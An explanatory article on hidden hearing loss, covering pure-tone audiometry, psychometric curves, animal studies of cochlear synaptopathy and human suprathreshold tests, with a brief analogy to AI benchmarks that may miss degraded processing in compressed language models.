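# Threshold and suprathreshold testing: hidden hearing loss as a model for AI evaluations that miss degraded processing

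## What hearing tests and AI benchmarks measure

Hidden hearing loss is a hearing deficit that does not appear on an audiogram, the chart produced by a standard hearing test. The chart shows the quietest tone a person can detect at each of several pitches. People with hidden hearing loss detect quiet tones normally but cannot follow a conversation in a restaurant. Audiologists have responded with tests that use clearly audible sound under harder conditions, such as speech against background noise. People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) seem to face a similar problem. They judge AI models largely by scores on standard sets of questions, and a model that gets nearly every question right might still process its input worse than the score suggests.

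Popular Science's *Hidden hearing loss is hitting people of all ages* opens with Samantha Bassett, an air traffic controller in Portland, Maine. In May 2014 a burst of interference came through her headset into her right ear. Her audiogram afterwards was normal, and her doctor told her she had no hearing loss. But in bars and restaurants she could see lips moving and knew sound was coming out, yet could not make out the words. Before the accident she could follow three or four conversations at once, as air traffic controllers learn to do.

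Patients with this complaint are fairly common. Parthasarathy, Hancock and colleagues (2020), in *Bottom-up and top-down neural signatures of disordered multi-talker speech perception*, reviewed the first-visit records of 106,787 adults at a Boston hospital. Of these adults, 19,952 (19%) had normal audiograms in both ears, and 45% of that group had come mainly because they felt their hearing had declined. They number about 9,000, or 8% of the records, which the researchers round to one patient in ten. The share in the general population may differ, because these people had already sought help. The complaint can have more than one cause. Abouzari, Lin and Djalilian (2023), in *Hidden Hearing Loss*, count at least four faults in the nervous system that can impair the encoding of sound without changing the audiogram. The best known is cochlear synaptopathy, the loss of synapses between the inner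 ear's sensory cells and the auditory nerve.

### Finding the quietest audible tone

Audiologists call the standard test pure-tone audiometry. A pure tone is a sound of a single frequency, and the listener, wearing earphones in a quiet room, presses a button for as long as the tone is audible. The purpose, in the words that ASHA's *Guidelines for Manual Pure-Tone Threshold Audiometry* (2005) give American testers for instructing the listener, is "to find the faintest tone that can be heard". (ASHA is the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association.)

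The British procedure, set out in the British Society of Audiology's *Pure-tone air-conduction and bone-conduction threshold audiometry with and without masking* (2018), starts at 1,000 hertz with a tone that the listener can easily hear. The tester lowers the level in steps of 10 decibels (dB) until the listener stops responding, then raises it in steps of 5 dB until the listener responds again. After each such response, the tester lowers the level by 10 dB and repeats the ascent. The threshold is the lowest level at which the listener responds on at least half of the ascents, with a minimum of two responses at that level. The tester then repeats the search at 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 500 and 250 hertz, and moves to the other ear. Tones and pauses vary in length so that the tester can detect a listener who is pressing the button in a steady rhythm. The Society recommends against testing if room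 noise exceeds 35 dB(A) (decibels weighted to the ear's sensitivity).

Decibels are logarithmic, so each increase of 20 dB multiplies the pressure of the sound wave by ten (Liberman, 2017, *Noise-induced and age-related hearing loss*). On the physical scale, decibels sound pressure level (dB SPL), zero is near the faintest sound young adults can hear at 1,000 hertz. Because ears are less sensitive at most other frequencies, audiograms use a second scale, decibels hearing level (dB HL), which sets zero at each frequency to a norm for healthy young ears. A person with thresholds around 0 dB HL hears as well as that norm, and higher thresholds mean worse hearing.

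The definition of normal hearing is partly a convention. WHO's *Deafness and hearing loss* sets the limit at thresholds of 20 dB or better in both ears. The British Society of Audiology's category of mild loss begins at an average of 21 dB HL over five frequencies. According to Spankovich and Le Prell (2017), most population studies average four frequencies and set the limit at 20 or 25 dB HL. Someone with thresholds of 10 dB at every frequency up to 2,000 hertz and 45 dB at 4,000 hertz has a four-frequency average just under 19 dB, which counts as normal under either limit. Parthasarathy and colleagues were stricter and required good thresholds at every frequency they examined. But Spankovich and Le Prell point out that a person with normal thresholds today may have had thresholds 15 to 20 dB better ten years earlier. A 20 dB loss means that the faintest audible tone needs ten times the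 sound pressure it once did.

### Sound above the threshold

A sound is suprathreshold if it is louder than the faintest sound a listener can detect. For most people, this includes ordinary conversation. A suprathreshold test uses sounds well above the detection limit and measures how accurately the listener processes them. *What an Audiogram Measures (and What It Misses)*, a patient guide from the University of California, San Francisco, gives as examples filtering out background noise, telling similar sounds apart and understanding rapid speech.

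Audiologists have never claimed that the audiogram measures these abilities. The ISO standard for the test, *Acoustics audiometric test methods pure tone air and bone conduction audiometry*, expressly excludes procedures at levels above the listener's threshold. The British Society of Audiology says clinicians must not use its hearing loss categories as the sole measure of difficulty in background noise, which it describes as "the primary complaint of individuals with hearing loss".

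The terms can be confusing because a suprathreshold test can also produce a number that researchers call a threshold. Parthasarathy and colleagues asked 23 young and middle-aged volunteers with normal audiograms to repeat four digits spoken by one man while another man and a woman spoke digits at the same time. The researchers varied how loud the first man was relative to the others and found the ratio at which each volunteer got 70.7% of answers fully correct. This ratio, which they call the speech reception threshold, measures how loud the target voice must be relative to the competing voices for a listener to understand it, and has little to do with how faint a sound the listener can detect. The volunteers' thresholds spanned about 7 dB, even though all of their audiograms were normal.

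Charles Liberman, a Harvard neuroscientist who helped discover noise-induced synaptopathy, told Popular Science that the audiogram is like an eye test in which the doctor asks whether there is a chart on the wall but never asks the patient to read the bottom line. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the audiogram is very good at detecting one common kind of damage.

Sound makes the eardrum and the small bones of the middle ear vibrate, and these set fluid moving in the cochlea, the spiral tube of the inner ear. A human cochlea holds roughly 10,000 outer hair cells, which amplify the vibration, and 3,200 inner hair cells, which convert it into a chemical signal. That signal crosses synapses to the roughly 40,000 fibres of the auditory nerve, with 4 to 13 fibres attached to each inner hair cell. The fibres run to the cochlear nucleus, the first processing station in the brain. A complete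 loss of outer hair cells removes the amplification and, according to Liberman, raises thresholds by 40 to 60 dB, which an audiogram would clearly show. A partial loss of synapses affects a later step in this pathway and can leave thresholds unchanged.

### What a threshold leaves out

Psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, has a standard picture of all this. The psychometric function is the curve of a person's correct or positive answers against the strength of the stimulus. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, write it in this general form:

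ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · F(x; α, β)

Here x is the strength of the stimulus and ψ is the probability of a correct or positive answer. F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The parameter α sets its position along the stimulus axis, and so the threshold, and β sets its slope. The guess rate γ is the lower limit of ψ, which is how often a person answers "yes" when there is nothing to hear or, in a test with two choices, the 50% of answers that guessing gets right. The lapse rate λ is the share of answers that are still wrong however strong the stimulus gets, so ψ levels off at 1 − λ.

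*Tonal Tinnitus Does Not Interfere with Tone Detection* (Borst and Goedegebure, 2025) reports such curves for tones in quiet, measured in 18 people with tinnitus and 18 without. One listener without tinnitus had a threshold of 32.8 dB SPL, a slope of 0.19, a false alarm rate (γ) of 0.02 and a lapse rate of 0.003. The paper's version of F is 1 − exp(−10^(β(x − α))). The middle column below shows this listener's chance of reporting a tone, calculated from those values. The last column shows the same for an imaginary listener with the same threshold and half the slope.

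| Tone level (dB SPL) | Measured listener | Same threshold, half the slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22.8 | 3% | 12% |
| 27.8 | 12% | 30% |
| 32.8 | 64% | 64% |
| 37.8 | 99.7% | 95% |
| 42.8 | 99.7% | 99.7% |

A tester who worked through these levels in 5 dB steps would usually record 32.8 dB for the first listener, since that is the lowest level with responses at least half the time. The second listener would often get the same result. The audiogram doesn't record the slope or the lapse rate. Borst and Goedebegure note that procedures that move the level up and down after each answer find thresholds efficiently but are less efficient at estimating the slope or the false alarm rate. To measure the whole curve, they had to present fixed levels in random order, with 180 trials for each frequency.

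Researchers estimate lapse rates mostly to correct for them. *Fitting the psychometric function* (Treutwein and Strasburger, 1999) describes how they generally assume that the sense organ works perfectly at high stimulus levels and attribute any misses to faulty equipment or wandering attention. In an example from Wichmann and Hill, an observer in a visual task answers correctly on the first 49 trials with the strongest stimulus, then blinks on the fiftieth and guesses wrong. If the fitted curve has to reach 100%, that one error cuts the estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560. Allowing a small lapse rate brings it back to 1.062. Wichmann and Hill cap the lapse rate at 6% and suggest that an observer who lapses more often needs encouragement or possibly replacement. This is sensible if the aim is to measure a sense organ, but it means treating errors on easy material as a nuisance, even though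 someone relying on the observer's answers might care about those errors most.

A more basic limit is that a curve for tones in quiet describes only detection, however carefully it is measured. The curve is flat once the tone is plainly audible, so two people may get the same results there even if only one of them can separate two voices. Telling them apart requires a different task, which has its own curve.

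### Language models and their scores

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It answers a question by continuing the text that contains the question. The program is a neural network, a stack of layers, each of which transforms a long list of numbers and passes the result on. These intermediate numbers are called the model's internal activations. The final layer gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Users normally see only the text that the model produces.

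A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the results of 4,395 models on 19 benchmarks, with each score an average accuracy between 0 and 1. One family of tasks consists of multiple-choice questions with 2 to 19 options. The scoring software counts the letter that the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so a model never leaves a question blank, and blind guessing among five options gives an accuracy of about 20%.

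The rule also discards information. Suppose one model puts 96% of its probability on the right letter out of five, while another puts 24% there and 19% on each of the wrong letters. Both answers are marked correct. Other benchmarks ask for written answers or working computer code, but if these are marked only as right or wrong, an answer the model nearly got wrong counts as much as one it would reliably get right.

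Test theory also has an S-shaped curve for such questions, the item response curve, which plots the chance of a correct answer against the test-taker's ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* uses the version with three parameters: the question's difficulty, a slope called discrimination, and a guessing rate. This version has no lapse rate to account for slips on easy questions, so the curve approaches 100% as ability increases.

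A test's ceiling is the region near 100% of its scale, where it can barely distinguish between test-takers. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score in that region. Suppose that a company compresses a model to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed version scores as well as the original on a saturated benchmark. The compressed version may be just as good, or it may have lost an ability that the benchmark does not test, just as detecting tones in a quiet booth does not test the ability to separate voices. Such a loss would be hidden degradation, a loss in how a system processes its input that its standard test scores do not show. If it occurs, better tests might expose it, either by making familiar tasks more demanding or by examining the model's activations directly. Direct examination is easier for AI researchers than for audiologists, because anyone with full access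 to a model can record every activation, whereas nobody can yet count the synapses in a living person's ear. However, audiologists can compare a patient's results with a norm for healthy young ears, and language models have no equivalent norm.

The comparison between hearing tests and AI benchmarks draws on two separate literatures, and there is no established research programme behind it. It can suggest what to look for in a model, but evidence that a model has a hidden loss has to come from experiments on models. In hearing research, the damage is well documented in laboratory animals, but researchers still disagree about how much of people's trouble hearing in noisy restaurants it explains.

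## How the auditory nerve can be damaged while the audiogram stays normal

For decades, hearing researchers believed that loud noise harms the hair cells first, and that auditory nerve fibres die only later because they have lost the cells that drive them. The timing seemed to fit, since hair cells die within hours or days of a loud exposure, while the bodies of the nerve cells take months or years to disappear. In the early 1980s, researchers saw nerve endings swell and burst within a day of loud noise. But the swelling went away as thresholds recovered, and most people concluded that the connections had recovered too. According to Liberman, nobody checked for years, because the endings are invisible on ordinary microscope slides and counting them with an electron microscope is extremely slow.

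Liberman's colleague Sharon Kujawa found the first clue. She exposed young mice to noise that permanently raised their thresholds by about 40 dB, then let them age for two years. By then they had lost about half of the nerve cell bodies in the high-frequency half of the cochlea, while unexposed mice of the same age had lost less than 5%. Neither group had lost a significant number of hair cells. Kujawa and Liberman suspected that the noise had immediately disconnected the nerve from the hair cells, and that the nerve cell bodies had then taken two years to die.

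### The 2009 mouse experiment

In *Adding Insult to Injury*, Kujawa and Liberman (2009) exposed 16-week-old male mice to two hours of noise at 8 to 16 kilohertz (kHz) and 100 dB SPL, which they chose to be mild enough to raise thresholds only temporarily. They then measured the animals' hearing in two ways.

The researchers used two tests. In the first, the auditory brainstem response, they played brief tones to an anaesthetised mouse and recorded the resulting voltage from electrodes under its skin. The recording shows a series of waves, and the first, wave I, is the summed activity of the auditory nerve. The second test measured otoacoustic emissions, which are faint sounds that the ear produces. When two tones enter a healthy ear, the outer hair cells generate additional tones, which a microphone in the ear canal can pick up. These emissions do not depend on the nerve, so if they are normal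 and wave I is small, the fault probably lies in the inner hair cells or the nerve.

One day after the noise, thresholds were about 40 dB higher at the worst-affected frequencies. By two weeks they were back to normal, and they stayed there. The researchers also examined the cochleas under a microscope and found every hair cell in place. To count synapses, they stained the ribbon, a small structure inside the hair cell that marks each connection. Nearly every auditory nerve fibre has just one ribbon opposite its ending, so the number of ribbons is a good estimate of the number of connected fibres. These were the results eight weeks after the noise, compared with normal ears:

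| Measure | 12 kHz region | 32 kHz region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | normal | normal |
| Otoacoustic emissions | normal | normal |
| Wave I for an 80 dB tone | about 30% smaller | over 60% smaller |
| Synaptic ribbons | about 10% fewer | about 50% fewer |

The synapses in the 32 kHz region had disappeared within 24 hours, the earliest time the researchers looked. The ribbon counts may understate the damage, because some remaining ribbons no longer faced a nerve ending. Almost all the cell bodies were still there at two weeks, but about half had gone after two years. The noise was at 8 to 16 kHz but did the most damage at 32 kHz. Liberman explains that loud sounds vibrate the cochlea most strongly at a place that responds to higher frequencies when sounds are quiet.

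The likely cause is glutamate, the chemical inner hair cells release to signal to the nerve. Too much of it can poison the nerve ending. Researchers can produce the same swelling without sound by washing the cochlea with drugs that mimic glutamate, and can partly prevent it with drugs that block glutamate. Liberman considers the details unsettled, since a single shockwave also destroys synapses and may not involve prolonged exposure to glutamate. Ageing has a similar effect, even without loud noise. Mice lose synapses before they lose outer hair cells or their thresholds rise, and about half their synapses are gone by the end of their lives. It is unclear whether noise and ageing work through the same mechanism.

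Kujawa and Liberman also explain why thresholds recovered. The threshold of wave I is the quietest tone that produces a response just above the electrical noise of the recording. If half the fibres are gone, the response to any given tone is about half as large. But near threshold, a fibre's firing rate climbs steeply as the tone gets louder, and a slightly louder tone also activates neighbouring fibres, so an increase of a few decibels is enough to make up for the missing fibres. In the exposed mice, the level needed to produce a 0.25 microvolt response at 32 kHz had risen by less than 5 dB, although the responses to loud tones had more than halved. Behavioural tests can miss the loss too. Kujawa and Liberman cite a 1953 experiment in which cutting part of the auditory nerve did not impair cats' ability to detect tones. Liberman later estimated that nerve loss has little effect on the audiogram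 until it exceeds about 80%.

These findings matter for safety rules, because American limits on workplace noise aim to prevent permanent threshold shifts and treat temporary ones as harmless. The term "hidden hearing loss" came two years later. Oxenham (2015), in *Characterizing individual differences in frequency coding*, credits it to Roland Schaette and David McAlpine. Their 2011 study found that people with tinnitus (ringing or other sounds with no outside source) had a smaller wave I than people without it, though both groups had normal audiograms.

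### Which nerve fibres disappear

Thresholds may also recover because of which fibres the noise destroys. Auditory nerve fibres fire even in silence. Those with a high spontaneous rate, about 60% of the total, respond to very quiet sounds but reach their maximum firing rate within about 30 dB of their threshold. Fibres with a low spontaneous rate respond only to louder sounds, and some keep firing faster as the level rises over a range of 60 dB. In a noisy restaurant, the background alone can drive the high-rate fibres close to their maximum, leaving them little room to signal a voice, but the low-rate fibres can still do so. A person who had lost only low-rate fibres might therefore hear quiet tones normally but struggle with conversation in noise, as patients with hidden hearing loss report.

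*Noise-induced cochlear neuropathy is selective for fibers with low spontaneous rates* (Furman, Kujawa and Liberman, 2013) tested this idea by recording from single nerve fibres in guinea pigs. Nine animals heard noise of 4 to 8 kHz at 106 dB SPL for two hours, and 14 others served as controls. Two weeks later, the exposed animals had normal thresholds, but wave I was about 40% smaller for loud tones and up to 30% of synapses were lost. The researchers recorded from 382 fibres in the exposed animals and 367 in the controls. Among fibres tuned to frequencies above 4 kHz, those with low or medium spontaneous rates made up 47% of the control sample and 29% of the exposed sample. The surviving fibres seemed healthy, with normal tuning, thresholds and timing.

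These percentages are consistent with a loss confined to low- and medium-rate fibres. Out of 100 fibres in a control ear, 53 would have a high rate. If all 53 survived and made up 71% of the fibres remaining after the noise, about 75 fibres would remain. The ear would have lost more than half of its low- and medium-rate fibres and about a quarter of its fibres overall, which roughly matches the synapse counts. But Furman and colleagues could not rule out that the noise had instead changed the spontaneous rates of individual fibres. They think this unlikely, partly because noise damage to hair cells usually lowers the rates.

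The mouse, in which Kujawa and Liberman first found the problem, does not fit this pattern. Suthakar and Liberman (2021), in *Auditory-nerve responses in mice with noise-induced cochlear synaptopathy*, recorded from single fibres in the same strain of mice after noise that destroyed 40 to 50% of synapses in the high-frequency half of the cochlea. The mice had lost both high-rate and low-rate fibres. The remaining fibres fired more strongly than normal and responded more robustly to tones in continuous background noise. Guinea pigs regrow many nerve connections after noise and mice do not, so the two species may be at quite different stages two weeks after an exposure.

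Gerbils seem to fall in between. Jeffers, Bourien and colleagues (2021), in *Noise-Induced Hearing Loss in Gerbil*, concluded that noise at first affected all kinds of fibres, but that the lasting loss was mainly of low-rate fibres. Their evidence is less direct than single-fibre recordings, because they inferred the mix of fibres from an electrode that recorded the whole nerve's activity. Researchers still often treat selective loss as the general rule. For example, Vasilkov, Liberman and Maison (2025), in *Modeling the impact of cochlear nerve degeneration on speech recognition performance*, describe the damage as affecting mainly low- and medium-rate fibres.

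Mice lose both kinds of fibre and their thresholds still recover, so the audiogram can stay normal without selective loss. Selective loss matters more for explaining why people would have trouble hearing in noise, but the mouse evidence complicates that explanation. If the surviving fibres cope better with background noise than normal ones do, it is less clear that the animal should hear worse in noise.

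### Monkeys and people

Monkeys are closer to humans than rodents are, and noise damages their ears less easily. Valero, Burton and colleagues (2017), in *Noise-induced cochlear synaptopathy in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, exposed four anaesthetised macaques to a narrow band of noise around 2 kHz at 108 dB SPL for four hours. The researchers expected this exposure to cause permanent threshold shifts in guinea pigs, chinchillas and cats, but the monkeys' thresholds recovered completely. Synapse counts in two of the monkeys showed average losses of 12 to 27% in the high-frequency half of the cochlea. That is well below the 50% that mice can lose with a temporary threshold shift, though two monkeys are a very small sample. At 146 dB SPL, four monkeys suffered permanent threshold shifts of 30 to 55 dB and extensive hair cell loss. Their surviving inner hair cells had lost 50 to 75% of their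 synapses, but an audiogram would have shown the hearing loss.

Prendergast, Millman and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of noise exposure on young adults with normal audiograms II*, take the macaque results as a sign that synapse loss without other damage may be harder to produce in primates. A macaque study from Vanderbilt University, *Effects of Noise Exposure on Cochlear Anatomy, Auditory Physiology, and Hearing-in-Noise*, reports direct evidence that synapse loss impairs hearing in noise. It tested how well the monkeys detected tones, a much simpler task than following a conversation.

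Researchers can count the synapses in a person's inner ear only after death. Liberman describes an 89-year-old's ear that had only about 20% of the normal number of nerve connections, although few hair cells were missing. Jeffers and colleagues cite two larger studies of preserved temporal bones, the part of the skull that contains the inner ear. In people who had aged without ear disease, the loss of nerve fibres was about twice the loss of inner hair cells, and ears with noise damage had lost fibres faster. These studies make it very likely that human ears lose nerve connections much as other mammals' ears do.

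Studies of preserved ears are less informative about people like Samantha Bassett, the air traffic controller whose audiogram was normal after a burst of noise. Most older people also have raised thresholds, and researchers cannot tell from a preserved ear when its synapses disappeared or whether one loud event caused the loss. Liberman mentions one study that linked nerve loss measured after death to the person's word-recognition scores in life, but such records are rare. In 2025 Vasilkov and colleagues still considered the effects on perception poorly understood, and researchers disagree about the indirect tests for living people.

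### How much the loss of fibres should matter

A simple calculation gives some idea of how much hearing a person should lose along with the fibres. Oxenham (2016), in *Predicting the Perceptual Consequences of Hidden Hearing Loss*, uses signal detection theory, which treats perception as the problem of telling a signal apart from random variation. A nerve fibre's firing rate varies from moment to moment even when the sound does not change. If the average rate is R₁ without a tone and R₂ with it, and σ is the standard deviation of the rate, the fibre's sensitivity to the tone is:

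d′ = (R₂ − R₁) / σ

A larger d′ means that the tone is easier to detect. If N fibres vary independently, and the brain combines their signals in the best possible way, the total sensitivity is the square root of the sum of their squared sensitivities. For N identical fibres this comes to:

d′(total) = √N · d′

Losing half the fibres therefore divides sensitivity by √2, or about 1.4. In tone-detection experiments, d′ is proportional to the tone's intensity (the power it carries), so making the tone 1.4 times as intense, an increase of only 1.5 dB, restores the original sensitivity. In general, losing a share p of the fibres raises the threshold by −5 · log₁₀(1 − p) decibels.

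The same reasoning applies to other tasks. The last column below shows the smallest difference in level that a listener can detect between two clearly audible sounds, if they could originally detect 1 dB.

| Fibres lost | Sensitivity divided by | Rise in tone threshold | Smallest detectable level difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.5 dB | 1.4 dB |
| 75% | 2 | 3 dB | 2 dB |
| 90% | 3.2 | 5 dB | 3.2 dB |
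| 99% | 10 | 10 dB | 10 dB |

Audiologists measure thresholds in 5 dB steps, so losing 90% of the fibres would raise a person's threshold by only one step. Even a 99% loss could leave someone who started at 0 dB HL within the normal range. Oxenham notes that this may explain why chinchillas in another experiment showed only small threshold changes after losing 80% of their inner hair cells. The formula predicts a rise of about 3.5 dB for that loss.

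But the calculation also predicts small effects on many suprathreshold tasks. After a 50% loss, a listener who could tell apart tones differing by 1% in frequency would need a difference of 1.4%, and one who could detect a delay of 50 microseconds between the ears would need 71. Young people with normal hearing already differ from one another by a factor of ten or more on some of these tasks, so a 40% change would be very hard to spot without an earlier result from the same person. If the model is right, the loss of half the synapses might go undetected mainly because it does little harm.

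Oxenham calls the model "a very rough first approximation", and several of its assumptions are doubtful. It treats all fibres as equally informative, which they are not. If a 50% loss included nearly all the low-rate fibres, people might do much worse with loud sounds than the table suggests. The model also assumes that sensitivity declines smoothly as fibres disappear. But some brain cells may respond only when two fibres fire together, and if half of all fibres died at random, only a quarter of these cells would keep both inputs and still work. Finally, the model assumes that fibres vary independently. If they vary together, each one adds less information, and losing some of them matters even less.

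Another assumption is that the random firing of nerve fibres is the only thing that limits perception. The brain adds random variation of its own. If σ_C is the standard deviation of this later noise, the total sensitivity becomes:

d′(total) = N(R₂ − R₁) / √(Nσ² + σ_C²)

When the brain's own noise is much larger than the nerve's, sensitivity is proportional to N rather than √N. The predicted threshold changes then double, to 3 dB for a 50% loss and 20 dB for a 99% loss.

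Some evidence suggests that the model underestimates the harm in noisy conditions. AudiologyOnline's *From the Desk of Gus Mueller* describes an animal experiment in which the threshold for a tone in background noise rose by 5 to 10 dB once about 60% of the inner hair cells were lost. The formula predicts a rise of 2 dB, or 4 dB if the brain's noise dominates. However, losing an inner hair cell silences every fibre attached to it and can leave a gap at one frequency, so the comparison with scattered synapse loss is not exact. The model also does not cover speech in noise, which is what patients complain about, and Oxenham says this would need a more detailed approach.

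### Amplification in the brain

Damage to the nerve can also stay hidden because the brain amplifies the weakened signal, an effect called central gain. *Central gain restores auditory processing following near complete cochlear denervation* (2016) reports an extreme case, in which researchers destroyed more than 95% of the nerve synapses in adult mice but left the hair cells intact. The auditory brainstem response almost disappeared, and so did the animals' startle reflex to loud sounds. Yet the mice detected tones almost normally. As the signals from the nerve grew weaker, activity in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes sound, returned to normal levels or exceeded them. The midbrain, an earlier stage in the pathway, recovered less.

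Oxenham's equation that includes the brain's own noise, σ_C, suggests how this could help. Amplifying the signal from the nerve also amplifies the nerve's random variation, so it cannot replace the information the missing fibres would have carried. But it makes both signal and variation larger relative to noise that arises later in the brain, which brings the loss of sensitivity back towards the smaller, square-root prediction. For a 95% loss of fibres, the predicted rise in threshold would fall from 13 dB towards 6.5 dB.

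In these mice, the cortex regained its ability to represent features of sound that depend on how fast nerve cells fire, but not those that depend on the precise timing of their signals, such as rapid fluctuations in noise or speech. Milder damage also changes the cortex. *Fast-spiking GABA circuit dynamics in the auditory cortex predict recovery* describes mice that had lost about half of their high-frequency nerve synapses after two hours of noise at 98 dB SPL. Cells in their auditory cortex changed which sounds they responded to, and this change was only partly reversible.

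Central gain may also make hearing in noise worse. In *Cochlear neural degeneration disrupts hearing in background noise*, Resnik and Polley (2021) caused moderate damage to both auditory nerves in adult mice. The mice still detected tones in silence but missed more of them in background noise. Just before a miss, the researchers saw surges of noisy, synchronised activity in the auditory cortex. One of the researchers adds in a summary published by the Hearing Health Foundation, *Hearing Difficulties in Noise Traced to Altered Brain Dynamics*, that the cortex had become overactive and adapted less than normal to the background noise. Furman and colleagues suggest that this kind of overactivity may be one source of tinnitus. That would fit Schaette and McAlpine's study of people who had tinnitus, a small wave I and a normal audiogram.

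## How well suprathreshold hearing tests work in people

Researchers can only infer cochlear synaptopathy in a living person. They play clearly audible sounds and record how the auditory nerve or a reflex responds, or they ask the person to make out speech under difficult conditions. Most studies compare two groups of people with normal audiograms, one of which has probably lost many more synapses than the other, for example because its members are middle-aged or have played in bands for years. A difference between their results suggests that the test can detect the loss, but the groups may also differ in other ways.

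### Recording the nerve's response

The most common measure is the size of wave I, the auditory nerve's part of the brainstem response to sound. In people, the sound is usually a click. Prendergast, Guest and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of noise exposure on young adults with normal audiograms I*, played clicks at two levels, 7,480 times each, while electrodes on the head and neck recorded the voltage. A single response is too faint to pick out from the brain's other electrical activity, so researchers average thousands of them.

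Wave I is small in people, and its size varies for reasons unrelated to synapses. Men tend to have smaller waves than women, partly because their heads are larger. Hearing loss above 8 kHz, which the standard audiogram does not cover, may also shrink the wave. To compensate, researchers can place an electrode in the ear canal, closer to the nerve, or divide wave I by wave V, a later peak that comes from the midbrain. A large head should shrink both waves, so the ratio should correct for head size. But central gain can enlarge wave V, so a low ratio may reflect a weak nerve, an overactive midbrain or both. Wave I may also miss some damage. *Predicting Cochlear Synaptopathy in Mice* (2025) notes that a similar recording, made close to the cochlea, seems unaffected by loss of fibres with low spontaneous rates, probably because these fibres respond weakly to the start of a sound.

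An electrode in the ear canal also picks up a slightly earlier signal, the summating potential, which comes mainly from the hair cells. In this kind of recording, electrocochleography, wave I is called the action potential. If a person has lost nerve fibres but kept their hair cells, the summating potential should be unusually large relative to the action potential.

The envelope-following response uses a longer sound, a tone whose loudness rises and falls at a fixed rate. Nerve cells tend to fire in time with these changes, and the electrodes pick up a voltage that fluctuates at the same rate. A stronger fluctuation means the cells are following the sound more faithfully. The rate determines which cells contribute. Cells in the midbrain and cortex cannot follow changes as fast as 1,000 per second, so a response at that rate must come mainly from the auditory nerve.

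Responses at fast rates are weak, however. In *Increased listening effort and cochlear neural degeneration underlie behavioral deficits*, Zink, Zhen and colleagues (2025) used a rate of 1,024 per second. The response averaged 8 dB above the background electrical noise in young adults and 4 dB above in middle-aged ones. Musical training may also affect the result. *A Systematic Review* (Shenoy, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of a closely related response in 24 marching-band members and 24 people with little noise exposure. Noise exposure should have weakened the band members' responses, but one component was stronger, perhaps because musicians' brains learn to track sound more closely.

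### The middle-ear muscle reflex

A loud sound makes a muscle in the middle ear contract, which stiffens the chain of small bones and changes how much sound the ear absorbs. An audiologist triggers this reflex with a loud noise and measures the change with a second sound in the ear canal. The result is either the strength of the reflex or the quietest noise that triggers it. The auditory nerve carries the signal that triggers the reflex, so a loss of nerve fibres should weaken the reflex.

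Bharadwaj, Hustedt-Mai and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-species experiments reveal widespread cochlear neural damage in normal hearing*, cite indirect evidence that the reflex depends especially on fibres with low spontaneous rates. That would make it a better test than wave I if those fibres disappear first. Standard clinical equipment measures the reflex's effect at a single frequency, but the frequencies at which the effect is largest differ between ears, so Bharadwaj and colleagues measured it over a wide range. A weak reflex can also result from a problem in the middle ear, the brainstem or the muscle itself.

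### Difficult speech

In a speech test, the listener repeats words or sentences, and the tester makes the task harder by adding noise, other voices or echoes, or by speeding up the speech. The score depends on the ear, but also on vocabulary, memory, attention and skill at guessing from context.

Researchers can limit these influences by choosing simple material. *Impaired speech perception in noise with a normal audiogram* (Guest, Munro and colleagues, 2018) used a test in which three people speak at once, each naming a colour and a number. The listener reports what the person straight ahead said, choosing from four colours and four numbers, so language skills matter little. The competing voices are loud, at 80 dB SPL in total, to make the listener rely more on fibres with low spontaneous rates.

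### Studies that found signs of nerve damage

*Toward a Differential Diagnosis of Hidden Hearing Loss in Humans* (Liberman, Epstein and colleagues, 2016) tested 34 young adults with normal audiograms. Most of the 22 in the high-risk group studied music performance, while most of the 12 in the low-risk group studied communication disorders and knew that loud sound damages hearing. Both groups recognised more than 96% of words in quiet. The high-risk group did worse when white noise was 5 dB quieter than the words or equally loud, and the gap was larger when the researchers compressed the words to 45% or 65% of their length and added an echo.

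In the electrical recordings, the ratio of the summating potential (the hair cells' signal) to the action potential (the nerve's signal) also differed, averaging 0.46 in the high-risk group and 0.26 in the low-risk group. The ratio was higher mainly because the hair cells' signal was larger. The nerve's signal was only slightly smaller, and that difference was not statistically significant. A higher ratio can suggest nerve damage, but in animals with synaptopathy it rises because the nerve's signal shrinks while the hair cells' signal stays about the same.

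The high-risk group also had poorer hearing above 8 kHz, with thresholds about 20 dB higher at 16 kHz. Liberman and colleagues argue that this did not cause the speech problems, because word scores in all four difficult conditions correlated with the electrical ratio and none correlated with high-frequency thresholds. Guest and colleagues are unconvinced. They point out that the clicks were extremely loud, so damage at the high-frequency end of the cochlea could have altered the recordings. The words, at 35 dB HL, were too quiet to depend much on the fibres that the music students had supposedly lost.

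Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided some of these problems by testing animals and people in parallel. They exposed seven chinchillas to two hours of noise at 100 dB SPL, which destroys synapses in this species but leaves thresholds within 5 dB of normal. Two weeks later, the animals' middle-ear reflexes were less than half as strong as before. The ratio of wave I to wave V also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. The researchers had confirmed the synapse loss in a separate group of chinchillas given the same exposure.

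They then tested 166 people with normal audiograms: 55 young controls with little noise exposure, 53 young adults exposed to noise in a university marching band and shooting clubs, and 58 people aged 36 to 60. The groups' average thresholds were within 5 dB of one another at every standard frequency, and the two young groups also had similar thresholds up to 16 kHz. High-pitched noise triggered weaker reflexes in both the noise-exposed and the middle-aged groups than in the controls. When the noise covered a wider range of pitches, only the middle-aged group had weaker reflexes than the controls.

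Because the two young groups had such similar hearing above 8 kHz, this is probably the best evidence that noise damages the nerve in living people with normal audiograms. But the difference between the groups was fairly small, and the researchers did not test whether people with weaker reflexes had more trouble understanding speech.

Zink and colleagues tested speech in adults aged 18 to 25 and adults aged 40 to 55, all with normal audiograms. The older group had a weaker envelope-following response at 1,024 changes per second but not at slower rates. Middle-aged gerbils showed the same pattern. They had lost up to 20% of their synapses, and those with fewer synapses had weaker responses.

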